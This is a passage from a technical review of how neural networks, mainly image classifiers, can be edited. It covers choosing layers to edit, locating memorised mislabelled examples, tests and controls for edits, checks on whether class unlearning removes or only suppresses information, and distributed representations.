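Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, give an example that fits this explanation. They edited layer 17 of GPT2-XL, another language model, so that it gave Elon Musk's birthplace as Germany. In the original model, "South", for South Africa, became the leading candidate only at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" already led at layer 24, so the new answer developed differently across the layers from the old one. Editing layer 7, which tracing had identified, gave similar results. Benz and colleagues also traced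 the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three phrasings, and the trace peaked at layers 16, 12 and 20. These are individual cases, not a systematic test.

The findings on image classifiers and language models conflict less than they seem to. Both show that the choice of layer matters a great deal for an edit. The attribution score is meant to estimate the effect of the edit, whereas tracing measures what information a layer's activations carry, regardless of the edit. The image-classifier test also compared the layers of one network, while the language-model test examined whether tracing a particular fact adds any information beyond the choice of layer. Most of the language-model edits inserted a falsehood, while the image edits restored behaviour that the network already showed on clean pictures. Neither group tried both methods on the same networks, so nobody knows which of these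 differences matters most.

### Different changes, different layers

Fine-tuning experiments also show that the best layer to change is not always the source of an error. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained ResNets on one collection of images, then adapted them to a small set that differed in a known way. They retrained one block at a time with the rest frozen, and compared the results with retraining the whole network.

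| What differed in the new images | Test collections | Best part to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| The pixels, for example added noise | CIFAR-C, ImageNet-C | First block |
| The kinds of object within each class | Living-17, Entity-30 | A middle block |
| The link between features and labels | CIFAR-Flip, Waterbirds, CelebA | Last layer |

In every case, retraining only the best part of the network worked better than retraining all of it. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, retraining only the first block was almost 3% more accurate on average.

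The edge filter from the start of the report shows why an early layer is a good one to change when the pixels change. If someone swaps dark and bright in every picture, the filter's channel no longer marks the same edges. Changing the weights from −1, 1 to 1, −1 restores the signal, so every later layer receives the same inputs as before. CIFAR-Flip changes the labels instead, swapping class 0 with class 9, class 1 with class 8 and so on. Reordering the outputs of the last layer solves it without changing any features.

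The original network was not trained on the inverted pictures, so it can't have stored a wrong judgement about them in its first layer. That layer is just where the smallest change corrects the errors. The same may be true of the last layer and the reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds.

The advantage over full retraining depends on having little data. Lee and colleagues found that it shrank on the corrupted images as they added training examples. It was largest when they adapted the network to unlabelled test images one after another. On corrupted ImageNet images, accuracy was 46.5% without adaptation, 49.0% when only the first block adapted, and 1.8% when all the weights could change.

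Lee and colleagues also tried choosing the layers automatically, using the size of the gradients in each layer. This beat retraining the whole network but not choosing the best layers by hand.

### Learned choices in vision transformers

In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network to choose which weights to edit. They suspected that causal tracing and gradient attribution, as used for language models, might not suit vision transformers, because both the data and the architecture differ.

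They first experimented on 100 photographs of volleyballs that a vision transformer had labelled "basketball". They fine-tuned groups of three neighbouring layers and checked how well each repair carried over to similar images and how much it affected predictions on unrelated ones. Fine-tuning the feed-forward parts of layers 8 to 10, out of 12, gave the best balance. Changing the attention parts did too much damage to predictions on unrelated images.

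For each image, the second network picks which rows and columns to change in the weight matrices of those three layers. To train it, Yang and colleagues pasted small patches from unrelated pictures onto photographs. The goal was to find weights that, when fine-tuned alone, made the classifier treat the patched photograph like the original, with a penalty for selecting too many. To make an edit, the user supplies one misclassified image and its correct label, and can raise a threshold to change fewer weights. In their own benchmark, this method gave the best trade-off between correcting similar errors and preserving predictions on other images. But they chose the three layers based on a single kind of mistake, and the work on surgical fine-tuning suggests that other kinds might require changing other layers.

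*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit in vision transformers for medical images. For each misclassified image, it adds noise, restores the feed-forward activations one layer at a time, and edits the three layers that best recover the probability of the correct label. The network misclassifies these images even without the noise, so the trace finds layers that carry some evidence for the correct label, which may not be the ones that cause the error.

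On a collection of skin lesion images, Liu and colleagues corrected 92 of 93 errors and lost 1.0 percentage point of test accuracy. Yang and colleagues' method, which they designed for one edit at a time, corrected 77 and lost 28.4 points. Liu and colleagues also restricted their changes to directions that barely affect 500 images the network already got right, which may explain most of the difference. They found that editing more layers corrected more errors but lowered accuracy further. They don't report results for three randomly chosen layers, so their results can't show that the layers they found by tracing were better than random ones.

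## Where memorised training examples are held

The tracing experiments on language models dealt with single facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The closest equivalent in an image classifier is a mislabelled training image for which the network has learned to give the wrong label. Suppose one photograph of a cat in the training data is labelled "truck". Everything the network learns from other photographs points to "cat", so if it still answers "truck" for this one, its weights must hold something specific to the image. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) describes memorisation in similar terms, as fitting data without using the patterns that training examples share.

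Researchers create memorised examples by randomly changing a known share of the labels before training. They then know which answers the network has memorised and can check whether an edit removes the wrong label and restores the true one.

### Returning a layer to earlier weights

In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues trained three convolutional networks (VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNet-18) on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. In their main experiments, they shuffled the labels of half the training images. They trained each network until it fitted more than 99% of the labels, or for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

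The networks learned the general rules first. Before they fitted the random labels, they assigned many of the mislabelled images to their true classes, although they were being trained to give the wrong ones. Stephenson and colleagues explain this through the gradients. Suppose a whisker channel's activation is 1 above its average for a cat and 1 below it for a truck. At the start of training, the weight from this channel to "cat" changes in proportion to the sum of these values over all images labelled "cat". The sum is 10 for ten correctly labelled cats, but 0 for five cats and five trucks that were given the label at random. The random labels therefore have almost no effect at first.

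To find where the network memorised the mislabelled images, the researchers measured how easily a flat boundary could separate them in each layer, grouped either by random label or by true class. In the early layers of the fully trained VGG-16, they were about as separable by true class as correctly labelled images, but barely separable by random label. From about the twelfth of the 13 convolutional layers, the random labels became much easier to separate and the true classes became harder. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds on a similar hypothesis, that some layers of a network trained on shuffled labels retain more ability to recognise the true classes than its output shows.

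The researchers then tested the late layers by rewinding, which means returning one layer's weights to their values at an earlier epoch and leaving the other layers unchanged. When they rewound the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which is followed by three fully connected layers, the network's accuracy on new images rose to more than 90% of its peak during training. Rewinding early layers did not produce a similar recovery. The last layer of AlexNet and the last two of ResNet-18 showed a similar effect, so the researchers concluded that memorisation happens mainly in late layers.

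### Retraining a layer on clean images

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) came to a different conclusion. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-9 and ResNet-50, and a small vision transformer. In most experiments, they gave 10% of the training images wrong labels.

They also rewound single layers, but measured accuracy on the mislabelled training images. On CIFAR-10, the networks reproduced fewer than 20% of the wrong labels until the 30th of 50 epochs. Yet rewinding a late layer to an epoch before the 30th had little effect on the memorised labels. The layers that mattered most differed between networks and datasets. In ResNet-50, the third block mattered most on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These layers also tended to matter for correctly labelled images.

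In a second test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its initial random weights, froze the rest of the network and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the layer was retrained without them. This can happen if an earlier layer already produces truck-like activations for a cat mislabelled as a truck. A last layer that learns the label "truck" only from real trucks will then apply it to the cat too.

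A high score in this test shows that the other layers hold enough information to reproduce the wrong labels. A low score is harder to interpret, because retraining may have found a different solution. When the researchers retrained the fifth layer on MNIST, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% but ended below 10%.

Maini and colleagues repeated the test with correctly labelled but unusual images, which a network tends to get right only if they are in its training data. They could retrain each layer of ResNet-9 on typical images alone, and the network still reached high accuracy on the unusual ones. They infer that this kind of memorisation is even more dispersed than memorisation of wrong labels. But an unusual cat shares some features with other cats, so general rules may account for part of that accuracy, which makes wrong labels the cleaner test.

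### Removing channels until the answer flips

The third experiment looked for memorised labels in single channels. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, Maini and colleagues searched a ResNet-9 as follows:

1. Use gradients to find the channel that matters most to the answer on this image and least to the answers on a random batch of other images.
2. Set that channel's activations to zero.
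3. Repeat until the network gives a different answer.

The search averaged the network's outputs over five noisy copies of the image so that it would not rely on the tiny changes that make adversarial examples work.

Flipping the network's answer required removing an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. The channels were spread across several layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image. Removing the channels for a mislabelled image also did less harm to performance on the rest of the training set, which is partly to be expected because fewer were removed.

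These counts measure how many channels must be removed to change an answer, which may be fewer than the number that support it. Suppose general features give the mislabelled cat a "cat" score of 4, while ten memorising channels add 0.5 each to "truck", for a total of 5. Removing three of them lowers "truck" to 3.5 and flips the answer, even though the other seven remain. For a correctly labelled cat, ten channels might add 0.5 each to "cat", for a total of 5, while the best wrong class scores 1. The search would have to remove nine of them to flip that answer. Ten channels support each answer, but the memorised one is easier to flip because the general features favour a different class.

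A different search might also find other channels. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that, in diffusion models that generate images, different pruning methods identify inconsistent sets of weights for the same memorised image. This result may not hold for classifiers.

### Why the two accounts differ

The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
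|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet-18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50 |
| Images | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) |
| Labels changed | Mainly 50% | Mainly 10% |
| Training | Up to 1,000 epochs, learning rate 0.0001 | 50 epochs, peak learning rate 0.1 |
| Main measure after rewinding | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on training images, by type of label |

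The measures are probably an important part of the explanation. Accuracy on new images shows whether rewinding a layer is enough to restore the general rules. Accuracy on mislabelled images shows whether the network needs that layer's final weights to reproduce what it memorised. A network could recover much of its general ability and still give some training images the wrong labels it memorised.

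The separability measure has a similar limit, because it detects a memorised label only in layers where the activations for images with the same random label cluster together. An early layer might pick out details that identify one photograph, and a late layer might use them to group it with trucks. The memorised answer would then depend on the early layer, even though the measure would not detect the label there.

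The share of wrong labels is a less likely cause, since Stephenson and colleagues found the same pattern of separability across a wide range of shares. Both groups also tested residual networks, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation. The training settings may matter, but neither group ran all of these tests on the same networks.

*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024), a study of networks trained without labels, partly reconciles these findings. It compared networks that had trained on a particular image with networks that had not. Its layer score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much more alike a layer's activations are for two altered copies of the image when the network has trained on that image. In a convolutional ResNet-9, the score rose from 0.091 in the first layer to 0.308 in the eighth. But each layer's input already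 reflects what earlier layers memorised, and the increase from one convolutional layer to the next was always between 0.027 and 0.034. Memorisation can therefore look strongest in late layers even when every layer adds about the same amount. This accumulation doesn't explain the abrupt change in VGG-16, however.

Wang and colleagues also scored single channels with

$$\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{rest}}$$

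where μ_max is the channel's average activation for the image that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other images. A channel with values of 9 and 1 scores 0.8. High-scoring channels occurred in every layer, including the first. In a ResNet-9 trained with labels, most channels in late layers responded more selectively to a class than to one image. A high score doesn't prove that a channel memorised an image, since an unusual picture might activate it strongly anyway. But zeroing the highest-scoring 10% of channels in a network trained without labels lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on its output from 70.4% to 49.2%, compared with 56.8% for random channels.

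More recent work on VGG also suggests that memorisation affects more than the last layers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared networks trained on true and random labels. With random labels, the weight matrices of the inner layers had a much higher rank, meaning they used more independent directions. This may be because true classes have a common structure that a few directions can capture, while random labels have none.

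### Giving memorised examples their own channels

Maini and colleagues also tried to decide in advance where a network would hold memorised examples. Ordinary dropout switches off random channels during training. Their version, example-tied dropout, keeps a fixed share of each layer's channels always on and assigns a small set of the remaining channels to each training image. Those channels are active only when the network is training on that image. After training, the researchers switch off all the assigned channels and keep the shared ones.

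The shared channels learn from every image, so a single cat image labelled "truck" conflicts with what they learn from other cats. That image's own channels have less of this conflict, so the wrong label is easier to store there. The method does not require identifying the wrong labels first.

The researchers tested it on a convolutional ResNet-9 trained on data with 10% wrong labels. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after they switched off the assigned channels.

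| Dataset | Mislabelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

In the first column, accuracy means agreement with the wrong label assigned to each image, so lower is better. Even a network that had never seen these images would sometimes pick that label by mistake. On CIFAR-10, the network gets 17.3% of new images wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would match the assigned label 1.9% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.08% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN. The measured figures are only slightly higher, so little of the memorised behaviour remained in the network's answers.

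The loss on correctly labelled images has a similar cause. Most of the images the network no longer recognised were ambiguous, exceptional or already mislabelled in the original dataset. Using more shared channels protected ordinary images better but also allowed more memorisation. In one series on CIFAR-10, increasing the proportion of shared channels from 10% to 60% raised accuracy on correctly labelled images from 86.9% to 95.0% and accuracy on the wrong labels from 2.8% to 6.9%. With standard dropout, the network kept 99.5% of the wrong labels.

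This experiment shows that training can confine memorised labels to chosen channels, but not that ordinary training does so. The method also can't help someone with a finished network. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, address that case in image classifiers. To remove corrupted data, they add new neurons, redirect the data to them, and then discard or deactivate those neurons. They report strong results for both isolated errors and errors that share a pattern, whether they know all or only part of the corrupted data.

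*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method for preventing memorisation during training. Alongside the normal classification output, a second output is trained to predict a random label assigned to each image. It can succeed only if the network's features carry information about individual images, so penalising its accuracy pushes the network to keep less of that information.

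### Separating weights by the curvature of the loss

Another method, described by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looks for memorisation in directions in the weights. It starts from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The curvature of the loss in a given direction indicates how sharply the loss rises when the weights move that way from a minimum.

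A memorised example often has high curvature, because a small change to the weights can make the network get it wrong. But different memorised examples depend on different directions in the weights. Suppose a direction that serves a general rule has a curvature of 1 for each of 100 images, while a memorising direction has a curvature of 20 for one image and 0 for the other 99. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.2, so the memorising direction is flatter across the whole dataset. An editor can therefore remove it by keeping only directions with high average curvature.

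For a weight matrix W, the method has four steps:

1. Average aaᵀ over the activation vectors a that enter the layer to get a matrix A. This is the matrix C from rank-one editing divided by the number of keys.
2. Average ggᵀ in the same way to get G, where g is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output.
3. Write W as a sum of rank-one parts, each built from an eigenvector of G and an eigenvector of A. The estimated curvature of a part is the product of the two eigenvalues.
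4. Keep the parts with the highest curvature until they reach a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

If G has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and A has 4 and 1, the four parts have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. To keep at least 75% of that total, the editor retains the first two parts and deletes the others.

Merullo and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer, not a convolutional network. They trained it on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images, then edited the feed-forward parts of its first and last blocks.

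| Network | Wrong labels reproduced | True labels given to the same images | Accuracy on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| After the edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

After the edit, the network classified the mislabelled images almost as well as validation images, which suggests that it had already learned the general rules but the memorised labels had overridden them. Calculating the curvature doesn't require a list of memorised images, but the researchers used one to choose which layers to edit.

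They don't claim that the edit removes memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back. Memorising and general directions were usually more clearly separated when training used stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Stephenson and colleagues used no weight decay, so the method might work less well on networks trained like theirs, even if it carries over to convolutional layers.

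## Checking what an edit changed

An edit that works at first, like Merullo and colleagues' removal of memorised labels, may still fail on similar images, harm other judgements, or stop working later. An edit elsewhere in the network might also have worked just as well.

### Six tests in order

Suppose a network calls any vehicle in snow a "snowplough", and an editor corrects this using one photograph of a truck. The tests below check claims about what the edit changed, from the narrowest to the widest.

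| Test | Images in the example | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| The edited case | The truck photograph | The edit did not do what the editor fitted it to do |
| New examples | Other trucks in snow | The edit fits details of one photograph |
| Other classes with the same concept | Buses and scooters in snow | The edit changed how the network treats trucks, not snow |
| Legitimate uses of the concept | Real snowploughs, ski slopes | The edit removed evidence that the network needs |
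| Overall accuracy | A sample of every class | The edit disturbed unrelated features |
| Shifted data | Blurred photographs, drawings | The repair, or the rest of the network, works only on images like the originals |

The order of the tests matters because an edit that changes nothing would pass the fourth and fifth. Those two tests are informative only if the edit has already passed the first three.

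The fourth test can expose a repair that works for the wrong reason. Fine-tuning the later layers of CLIP corrected many "iPod" errors, but Santurkar and colleagues suggested that it might have done so by adjusting class biases. A network biased against answering "iPod" will label a teapot correctly, but it will also miss real iPods.

For the fifth test, the editor should also list the classes that lost the most accuracy, because an average can hide them. An edit could reduce two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from perfect accuracy to zero and still stay within Santurkar and colleagues' limit of 0.25 percentage points.

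Damage can also go unnoticed when the test set is small. If an edit changes none of the answers on 60 photographs of snowploughs, the true rate of changed answers could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence.

### Blurred photographs and drawings

*Edit at your own risk* applied the sixth test to a VGG16, a vision transformer and a transformer version of CLIP. The shifted images included corrupted photographs, paintings and drawings of ImageNet classes, and photographs that a group of ResNet-50s had misclassified. It defines two penalties:

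$$P_{original} = \mathrm{Acc}(f_{edited}, \tilde D_{original}) - \mathrm{Acc}(f_{unedited}, \tilde D_{original})$$

$$P_{edit} = \mathrm{Acc}(f_{edited}, \tilde D_{edit}) - \mathrm{Acc}(f_{edited}, D_{edit})$$

Acc is accuracy, D is a set of test images, and the tilde marks its shifted version. The first penalty covers ordinary images, such as blurred dogs. The second covers the images the edit was meant to correct, such as blurred vehicles in snow.

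The researchers edited the VGG16 and the vision transformer to handle restyled concepts, as Santurkar and colleagues had done. Every editing method gave negative values, which the researchers interpreted as a loss of robustness. At every level of corruption, the low-rank edit harmed the VGG16's performance on ordinary corrupted images less than fine-tuning a single layer to match the same activations did.

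However, the sign of the second penalty is weak evidence. Suppose the edited network correctly classifies 80% of vehicles in snow, but only 60% when the pictures are blurred. The penalty is −20 points. If the unedited network falls from 55% to 35% on the same pictures, the edit adds 25 points on both sets, so blurring has not reduced its benefit. The first penalty has a smaller flaw, because it also includes any loss of accuracy that the edit caused on clear images. An editor should compare both networks on both versions of the images.

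For CLIP, the researchers fine-tuned either one layer or the whole network on digits, house numbers or distance estimation, then averaged the old and new weights. On each task, fine-tuning certain single layers preserved more accuracy on corrupted images than fine-tuning the whole network, at least for some of the averages. Other layers did worse. Layers that perform similarly on the edited task can differ in robustness, so testing on shifted images can help an editor choose between them.

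### Controls for a claim about location

All six tests measure whether the edit is a good repair. A claim about where the network makes the judgement also needs controls, because editing other parts of the network might have worked as well.

One control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen filters from the same layers. The random filters should match the chosen ones in typical activation, because removing filters that are nearly always inactive would change little. The comparison needs more than one random set. If the chosen set were no better than a random one, the probability of it beating all of 100 random sets by luck would be 1 in 101.

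Removing a few random filters from a convolutional network often changes almost nothing, as in Ghorbani and Zou's experiment, so an edit can easily have a larger effect than random removal. A larger effect shows that the chosen filters matter more than most, but another carefully chosen set might do equally well.

When an edit involves optimisation, the editor has to repeat the optimisation at each random site. Copying the finished change to another site would almost certainly fail, because it was fitted to the first. Wang and Veitch repeated the optimisation for the random attention heads that often matched their chosen ones.

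A stricter control is to run the same search and edit in other plausible layers. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), Gao, Unal and colleagues made ResNet-18s forget one class of CIFAR-10, first by changing all the weights and then by changing only the last layer. The SCRUB method trains a network to give different outputs from the original network on the forgotten class and similar outputs on the other classes. With SCRUB, accuracy on the forgotten class was 0% in both cases, and accuracy on the other classes was 91.4% when all the weights could change and 93.1% when only the last layer could. The success of changing all the weights therefore doesn't show that the earlier layers had to change.

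An editor can also test the theory behind an edit. *Edit at your own risk* tried low-rank changes without the memory formula that determines the direction of a rank-one edit. The results suggest that some of the formula's success comes from keeping the change low-rank. But the version without the formula did worse on shifted images of the edited concept, and the researchers did not test whether it carries over to other classes.

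The last control is fine-tuning with the same images and tuning effort as the edit. If someone tries 40 settings for a new method and one for fine-tuning, any difference in results may come from the extra settings tried. Santurkar and colleagues tuned both methods on the same validation images, but only their edit used the original image in each pair. Fine-tuning can use it too if a layer is trained to reproduce the original image's activations, as in *Edit at your own risk*.

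### An edit that passes the main test and fails a control

All the numbers in this example are invented. An editor scores the filters in block 4 of a network on 30 photographs of trucks in snow and removes the 20 that contribute most to the prediction "snowplough". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Unedited | 20 chosen filters, block 4 | 20 random filters, block 4 (average of 100 sets) | 20 chosen filters, block 3 | Last layer fine-tuned |
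|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 trucks used for the edit | 40 | 87 | 40 | 83 | 93 |
| New trucks in snow | 42 | 78 | 42 | 77 | 80 |
| Other vehicles in snow | 45 | 70 | 44 | 71 | 41 |
| Real snowploughs | 90 | 84 | 89 | 85 | 62 |
| All classes | 75.0 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| Other vehicles in snow, blurred | 30 | 54 | 29 | 55 | 27 |

The main result is the rise from 42% to 78% on new trucks. The repair also helps with other vehicles and still works after blurring, but the network does six points worse on real snowploughs. If none of the random sets came close to 78%, the choice of filters within block 4 mattered. Fine-tuning looks slightly better on trucks but fails on other vehicles and snowploughs, so it probably just made the network output "truck" more often in snow.

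The edit fails the control in block 3, where removing a different set of 20 filters gives nearly the same results. The editor can say that the error depends on the chosen filters in block 4 and that removing them is a useful repair, but not that the judgement is located in block 4.

The failed control suggests that the two sets are not backups for each other. If they were, removing only one would have left the error in place. The sets may form a chain, with block 3 detecting snow and block 4 passing the signal on. Or each may supply part of the evidence for "snowplough", so that losing either part changes the answer. Removing both sets would help to separate these explanations. In a simple chain, the margin would change no more than it does after one removal, whereas if the sets contribute separately, the effects of the two removals would add up.

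### Removal or suppression

An edit can stop a network from giving an answer by removing the information behind it or by suppressing that information, which leaves it in the network but stops it from affecting the output. Suppression may be enough for a spurious cue. It is not enough if someone has demanded the deletion of their data, or if later training could bring the answer back.

Editing the last layer is an easy way to suppress an answer. Suppose images of trucks give the final activations (3, 0) and the weights for "truck" are (2, 0), so the score is 6. Changing the weights to (−2, 0) makes the score −6. The network no longer outputs "truck", but the activations are still (3, 0), and a new last layer could easily use them to identify trucks.

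Gao and colleagues found that after unlearning in their ResNets, the weights for the forgotten class no longer aligned with that class's average activations, while the weights for the other classes still aligned with theirs. They also proved that, under idealised conditions and with fixed activations, training a network to get a class wrong reverses the weights for that class.

One test for leftover information about a forgotten class is to freeze the edited network and train a new linear classifier on its final activations, using images of every class. Two methods that train on false labels had reduced accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero, but the new classifier reached about 92.5% on that class, close to the original 94%.

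A probe needs its own control, because features that a network learned for other classes can also separate a class it has never seen. The usual control is a new network trained without the forgotten class. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) ran a similar test in *Erased, but Not Gone*, also with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both papers include the unlearning methods SCRUB and UNSIR. UNSIR damages the forgotten class with specially designed noise and then repairs the rest.

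| Network | Gao and colleagues: probe accuracy | Difference from control | Yong and colleagues: probe accuracy | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | +16.7 | 98.2% | +53.1 |
| Retrained without the class (control) | 77.4% | 0 | 45.1% | 0 |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | −2.6 | 46.0% | +0.9 |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | +7.9 | 54.2% | +9.0 |

The accuracies differ widely between the two papers, probably because the researchers trained the networks and probes differently, but the differences from the control are similar. In both papers, SCRUB left about as much readable information as retraining, and UNSIR left more. A probe accuracy of 75% therefore means little without a control to compare it with. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) makes the same point about unlearning in models split between several parties.

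The control also weakens some of the evidence for suppression. On CIFAR-100, a probe on Gao and colleagues' retrained network recognised the missing class 85.2% of the time. That was more often than on the original network (75.0%) or any of the unlearned networks.

Gao and colleagues also tried to prevent suppression by fixing each class's weights to its average activations, so that unlearning could not turn the weights away from those activations. Combined with UNSIR, this lowered the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%, far below the control, while accuracy on the other classes was 91.8%. But the network itself still recognised 12.9% of the forgotten class's images, and 80.7% with one of the false-label methods.

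### How quickly a class comes back

Relearning tests measure how easily further training restores a forgotten class. Yong and colleagues trained each network on five images of the class and counted the epochs until it recognised at least 90% of that class's test images.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
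| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Networks edited with SSD and POUR-D, two other unlearning methods, recovered the class sooner than the control and with less damage, so they had probably kept something useful for recognising it. The SCRUB network was fastest only because it got everything else wrong, presumably by labelling almost every image as the forgotten class. Recovery speed is therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy on the other classes.

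The tests can also disagree. Networks treated with the Amnesiac method never relearned the class within the time allowed, yet a probe identified it with 74.7% accuracy. SCRUB matched the control on the probe but not on CKA, which measures how similarly two networks represent the same images on a scale from 0 to 1. On the forgotten class, retrained networks scored about 0.78 to 0.84 with one another, but SCRUB scored 0.52 with them. A low score shows that a network differs from a retrained one, but it doesn't show that the network still holds the class.

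Other relearning tests need fewer real images or none. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) averages the activations of a few images of the forgotten class and rebuilds that class's last-layer weights from the average. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) includes a weaker test that retrains the last layer on only the other classes and checks whether the forgotten class reappears.

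Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, use no images at all to restore a class:

1. Generate random activation vectors and let the network's last layer classify them.
2. For each remaining class, keep the vectors that the last layer classifies most confidently, with their labels.
3. Take the vectors that it classifies least confidently, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, and label them as the forgotten class.
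4. Retrain only the last layer on both groups, then test the network on real photographs.

Ten unlearning methods were tested on ResNet-18s. The table gives five networks' accuracy on the forgotten class before and after this procedure, averaged over ten choices of that class.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0% → 32.7% | 0% → 46.7% | 0% → 39.4% |
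| SCRUB | 0% → 33.2% | 1.0% → 75.0% | 0% → 35.8% |
| SalUn | 8.4% → 80.9% | 0% → 35.7% | 0% → 22.8% |
| DELETE | 0% → 95.2% | 0% → 61.4% | 0.2% → 33.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% → 96.2% | 0% → 97.1% | 3.4% → 44.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the last three methods left far more to recover than retraining did. On TinyImageNet, eight of the ten methods ended below the control on average. SalUn looks like suppression on CIFAR-10 but not on the other two datasets, so a result from one dataset is weak evidence about a method in general.

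Dehghani and colleagues summarise their results with a score that combines the recovery of the forgotten class with the accuracy kept on the others. They subtract the control's score for the same class and report the largest difference among the ten classes. The largest difference shows the worst case, but it makes leftover information look more common than the averages do. All ten methods have a positive value on TinyImageNet by this measure.

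The same approach would suit edits that remove a network's reliance on a spurious cue. The editor could keep training the edited network on ordinary data, where the cue still predicts the label, and compare how fast it relearns the cue with how fast a network that never relied on the cue learns it.

### Damage from repeated edits

Edits that pass every test individually may still fail when combined. If each edit lowers overall accuracy by 0.25 percentage points and the losses add up, 100 edits lower it by 25 points.

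Activations can drift in the same way. Suppose each edit moves the activations of an unrelated image by 0.1. After 100 edits, they will have moved by 10 if every change points the same way, but only by 1 if the changes are all at right angles to each other. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the first case, linear growth, as a worst case for directions that normally carry weak signals. It argues that the real damage can be greater, because repeated edits also change the model's main directions.

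The larger experiments concern models that combine images and text. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply within 50 edits and fell almost to zero for two methods after 250. The researchers also compared the first and last quarters of the edits in one of the final models. With methods that change the model's weights, recent edits worked much better than early ones, which suggests that new edits had overwritten old ones. Another method, WISE, did equally badly on both, which is more consistent with interference among all the edits. *ReasonEdit* (2026) tested models after every 200 edits on a random sample of the edits so far, and also found a decline in methods that update weights.

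Panigrahi and colleagues saw similar overwriting in their convolutional fossil detector. An editor should therefore repeat the tests for all earlier edits after each new one. The editor should also measure lost accuracy against the original network rather than the previous version, because a series of small losses could each stay within the limit but together exceed it.

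## Whether distributed representations allow a clean location

In the snowplough example, an edit to block 3 worked about as well as one to block 4, so neither edit showed that the network makes the judgement in one place. Whether any judgement has a single location depends on what counts as a location and on how widely the network spreads its features over channels.

### Six tests

A part of a network is a clean location for a judgement if it passes all of these tests:

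1. Size: the part is a small share of the layer or network.
2. Removal: without the part, the network no longer makes the judgement.
3. Sufficiency: with only this part left in its layer, the network still makes the judgement.
4. Specificity: the network's other judgements hardly depend on the part.
5. Uniqueness: no other part of similar size would do as well.
6. Recurrence: the same part matters on other images, and a network trained again from a different random start has a matching part.

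Passing one test doesn't imply passing another. If a network classifies an image as a ski resort only when it detects both snow and a chalet, the snow channel passes the removal test but not the sufficiency test. If either one is enough, the snow channel passes the sufficiency test but not the removal test. All 512 channels of a VGG-16 layer together pass both tests, so the list must also include size.

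### Three views of where a judgement is

The first view is that a few channels account for most of a judgement. Its best evidence is the ski-resort experiment, in which 20 of 512 channels accounted for nearly all of a layer's contribution. There is also reason to expect individual channels to matter, because ReLU acts on each one separately. Suppose snow and water have a channel each, and a picture gives −1 for snow and 1 for water. ReLU turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1), which removes the negative snow value and keeps the water value. If snow instead lies along (1, 1) and water along (1, −1), the same picture gives (0, −2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), so the water value is lost too. A network can avoid such losses by giving each feature its own channel.

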